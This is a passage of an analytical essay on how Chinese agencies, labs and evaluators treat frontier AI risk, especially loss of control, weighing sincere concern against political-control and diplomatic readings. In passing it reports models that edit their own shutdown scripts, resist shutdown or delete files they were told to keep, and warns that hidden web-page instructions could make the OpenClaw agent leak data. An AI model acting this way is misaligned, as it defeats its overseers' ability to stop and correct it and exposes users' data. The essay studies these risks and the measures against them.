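In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers five areas in more detail. It also adds "mis-evolution", the researchers' term for unwanted changes in an agent as it expands its own memory and tools. A single check before release would miss these changes.

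The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now also has influence over official standards as chair of a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", AI Safety in China reports. The vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, a centre that evaluates the security of information technology, and CAICT.

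TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, were more conventional. They included agent safety, guardrails, human-like chatbots, personal data and risk grading for applications. Standards on agents and guardrails could cover a model that ignores a stop command, but loss of control is not on the list.

CAICT also tests models itself. In February it released version 2.0 of its AI safety benchmark, which added a section on frontier safety covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This was unexpected, because CAICT had recently ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

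CAICT's published results cover much less than it says it can test. Its 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were about agents on phones and other devices, and the categories announced for the first half of the year left out part of the new benchmark. CAICT also does not name the tested models in its results, and registration is voluntary, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers therefore cannot use such results to find out which models resist shutdown, and a developer whose model would do badly can choose not to register.

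More research groups are entering the field. In February a Beijing institute with close ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for frontier risks. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argued in a paper summarised by AI Safety in China that the country still lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track how they spread. They want a permanent centre for this. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change that quickly.

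The published frontier tests cover only a few of the best-known Chinese models. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models.

### What Concordia AI's monitor has found

The monitor gives each model a risk index in four areas. In one year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Loss of control was therefore the fastest-growing risk by the monitor's own measure. The index is not a probability, so the 50% rise does not mean that AI has become 50% more likely to escape.

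In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. By August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitor in July, so that jump may not be comparable with the earlier percentages.

Companies have a stronger commercial reason to guard against misuse than against loss of control. A company will face bad headlines, and perhaps a regulator, if its chatbot explains how to make a poison, but usually not if its model edits a shutdown script in a laboratory.

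Concordia AI supplies a large share of the public evidence that Chinese institutions take these risks seriously. It tested DeepSeek's model for a fee, wrote one framework with Z.AI and another with Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs the monitor and publishes AI Safety in China. Gabriel Wagner, who told reporters in September that Beijing and Amodei had more in common than people assume, writes for that newsletter. Concordia has shown some independence by publishing a result its client probably disliked. But when several of these sources agree, the evidence often comes from Concordia alone.

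### What Samm Sacks thinks the West misreads

The best-known recent case for taking China's concern seriously is a Financial Times article by Samm Sacks (2026), a senior fellow at the think tank New America, published in November shortly before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Sacks objects to a claim she often hears from Western commentators that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks people use this claim as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. The newspaper Al Bayan published an Arabic translation, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China").

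Sacks does not deny that political control is central. She cites Chen Yixin's article on hostile forces and the 2023 rules on generative AI, and says officials review models before release mainly to check that they comply with censorship. She argues that this account is incomplete, because people inside China hold many different views about AI.

Her strongest evidence on loss of control is a September frontier risk report associated with the CAC. She says a reader could mistake it for an American or European memo. It covers risks from attacks on power, transport and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for pre-deployment evaluation, monitoring and verification. She treats it as a companion to version 3.0 of TC260's Framework.

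Sacks also argues that some Chinese rules are stricter than Western ones. When she visited in the summer, technology companies told her they were worried about new rules on companion chatbots, which some users have come to depend on and which can contribute to self-harm. Some firms took their agents out of app stores to be sure they complied. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property.

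The chatbot example supports her general point that Beijing regulates AI for reasons other than censorship. It is less helpful on loss of control, where a critic could use it against her. Chinese regulators can frighten companies into withdrawing products, and have done so over emotional dependence, but their warnings about superintelligence remain in reports and frameworks that no company has to follow.

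According to Sacks, Chinese regulators often act after an incident, when the Party needs to show that it has heard the public. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan, for instance, drew the leadership's attention to Baidu's driverless cars. By this logic, China may lack binding rules on loss of control only because no Chinese AI has yet caused a public scandal by escaping. This explanation is plausible, but waiting for an incident would be dangerous with a system that people cannot switch off.

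Other specialists see concern gradually becoming policy. Sheehan and Singer found growing worry about loss of control in TC260's 2025 plans. Leia Wang, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters that China had shifted this year from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, The News International reports. This matters for loss of control because a model can delete files it was told to leave alone even if everything it writes is politically acceptable. Wang cautioned that neither China nor the United States seems ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

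Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want the next version of their model AI law to cover "extreme safety risks". The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a proposal that developers monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by technical loss of control. In the newsletter's view, a national law is now more likely to include such risks, if China passes one at all.

### The sceptics' case

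Sceptics give more weight to what the state enforces. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, argues in its July report on digital rights that the Party is trying to shape the world's AI and the rules governing it, while imposing extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI at home. On this view, "controllable AI" mostly means AI that the Party controls. Arcesati notes in DigiChina that the wording allows this reading.

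A milder sceptical view is that the official language may be aimed partly at foreigners. The newsletter AI Under Heaven, by a former staff writer at The World of Chinese, calls the Shanghai conference a "shopfront" for presenting China's products and governance ideas to foreigners. Xi made his most explicit remark about AI-specific loss of control at that conference. Many of the Chinese test reports are also in English, which is normal for AI research but also makes them easy for diplomats to use.

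The sceptics' best evidence is the difference in enforcement between political content and loss of control. A company must satisfy officials about a chatbot's political content before offering it to the public in China, but it need not tell anyone if it publishes the weights of a model that edits its own shutdown script. If Beijing feared both problems equally, one would expect it at least to require companies to report such behaviour.

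But the domestic work is hard for the sceptics to explain. TC260's working group and CAICT's benchmark are aimed at Chinese companies, and few foreign voters or diplomats will ever hear of them. Censorship doesn't require measuring self-replication either, so a government interested only in political control could have left that subject to the Americans.

### Do the agencies agree with one another?

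Different parts of the state may want different things, which might explain some of the contradictions, such as why the CAC has spoken publicly of extreme loss of control while the NDRC's published remarks in November left it out. The CAC has its own reasons to keep raising the subject. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the regulator had stopped rushing out binding rules and instead kept its influence through the annual updates of the Framework.

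Responsibility for AI safety in China is also spread across at least eight bodies, including the foreign ministry and the army, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The United States is similarly fragmented, with no single institution in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release, so fragmentation alone is not a sign of insincerity.

The agencies that worry about AI and those that promote it overlap. The head of the National Data Administration, which is under the NDRC, said of OpenClaw that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy tool that can do everything. The NDRC's spokesman had called in July for people to lead the development of AI.

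Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, attribute the tension to changes over time rather than differences between government agencies. They argue that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how strong the leadership thinks the country's technology and economy are. If they are right, the success of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 should make Beijing more willing to regulate, and a weak economy or tighter chip controls should make it less willing. Pressures in both directions were present in November 2026.

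It is also possible that most officials sincerely believe the danger is real but don't find it very frightening. CNA reports that while Americans debate whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, Chinese policymakers largely see it as powerful but governable. That view would help explain why China has a growing body of tests and guidance but little that would delay a product.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

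The response to OpenClaw illustrates how hard it is to infer motives from actions. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The cyber emergency team warned in mid-March that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the state security ministry followed a week later with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing, using and removing OpenClaw. The table compares this episode with three others.

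| Observation | If the concern is real | If the language serves control or diplomacy | If agencies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick warnings about OpenClaw | Officials act when an agent threatens users | Leaks and misinformation threaten the state | Several bodies each issued their own advice |
| DeepSeek's outside test | A developer wants to know its model's faults | Openness reassures foreign customers and regulators | Little bearing, as no agency seems to have ordered it |
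| Mostly security bodies among the vice-chairs of TC260's working group | They have experience with dangerous software | They keep AI safety close to state security | Each institution gets a seat |
| No public official reply on Kimi K3 | No rule applied to a test abroad | Silence avoids embarrassment | No agency was clearly responsible |

Actions with a downside for Chinese companies are harder to dismiss than statements. Z.AI lost two weeks in a fast-moving market through its delay, and the companies that withdrew chatbots lost users. CAICT could provide similar evidence by publishing loss-of-control scores with model names, because Chinese developers would then have to answer for bad results at home. So far no Chinese authority appears to have held up a model because it resisted shutdown.
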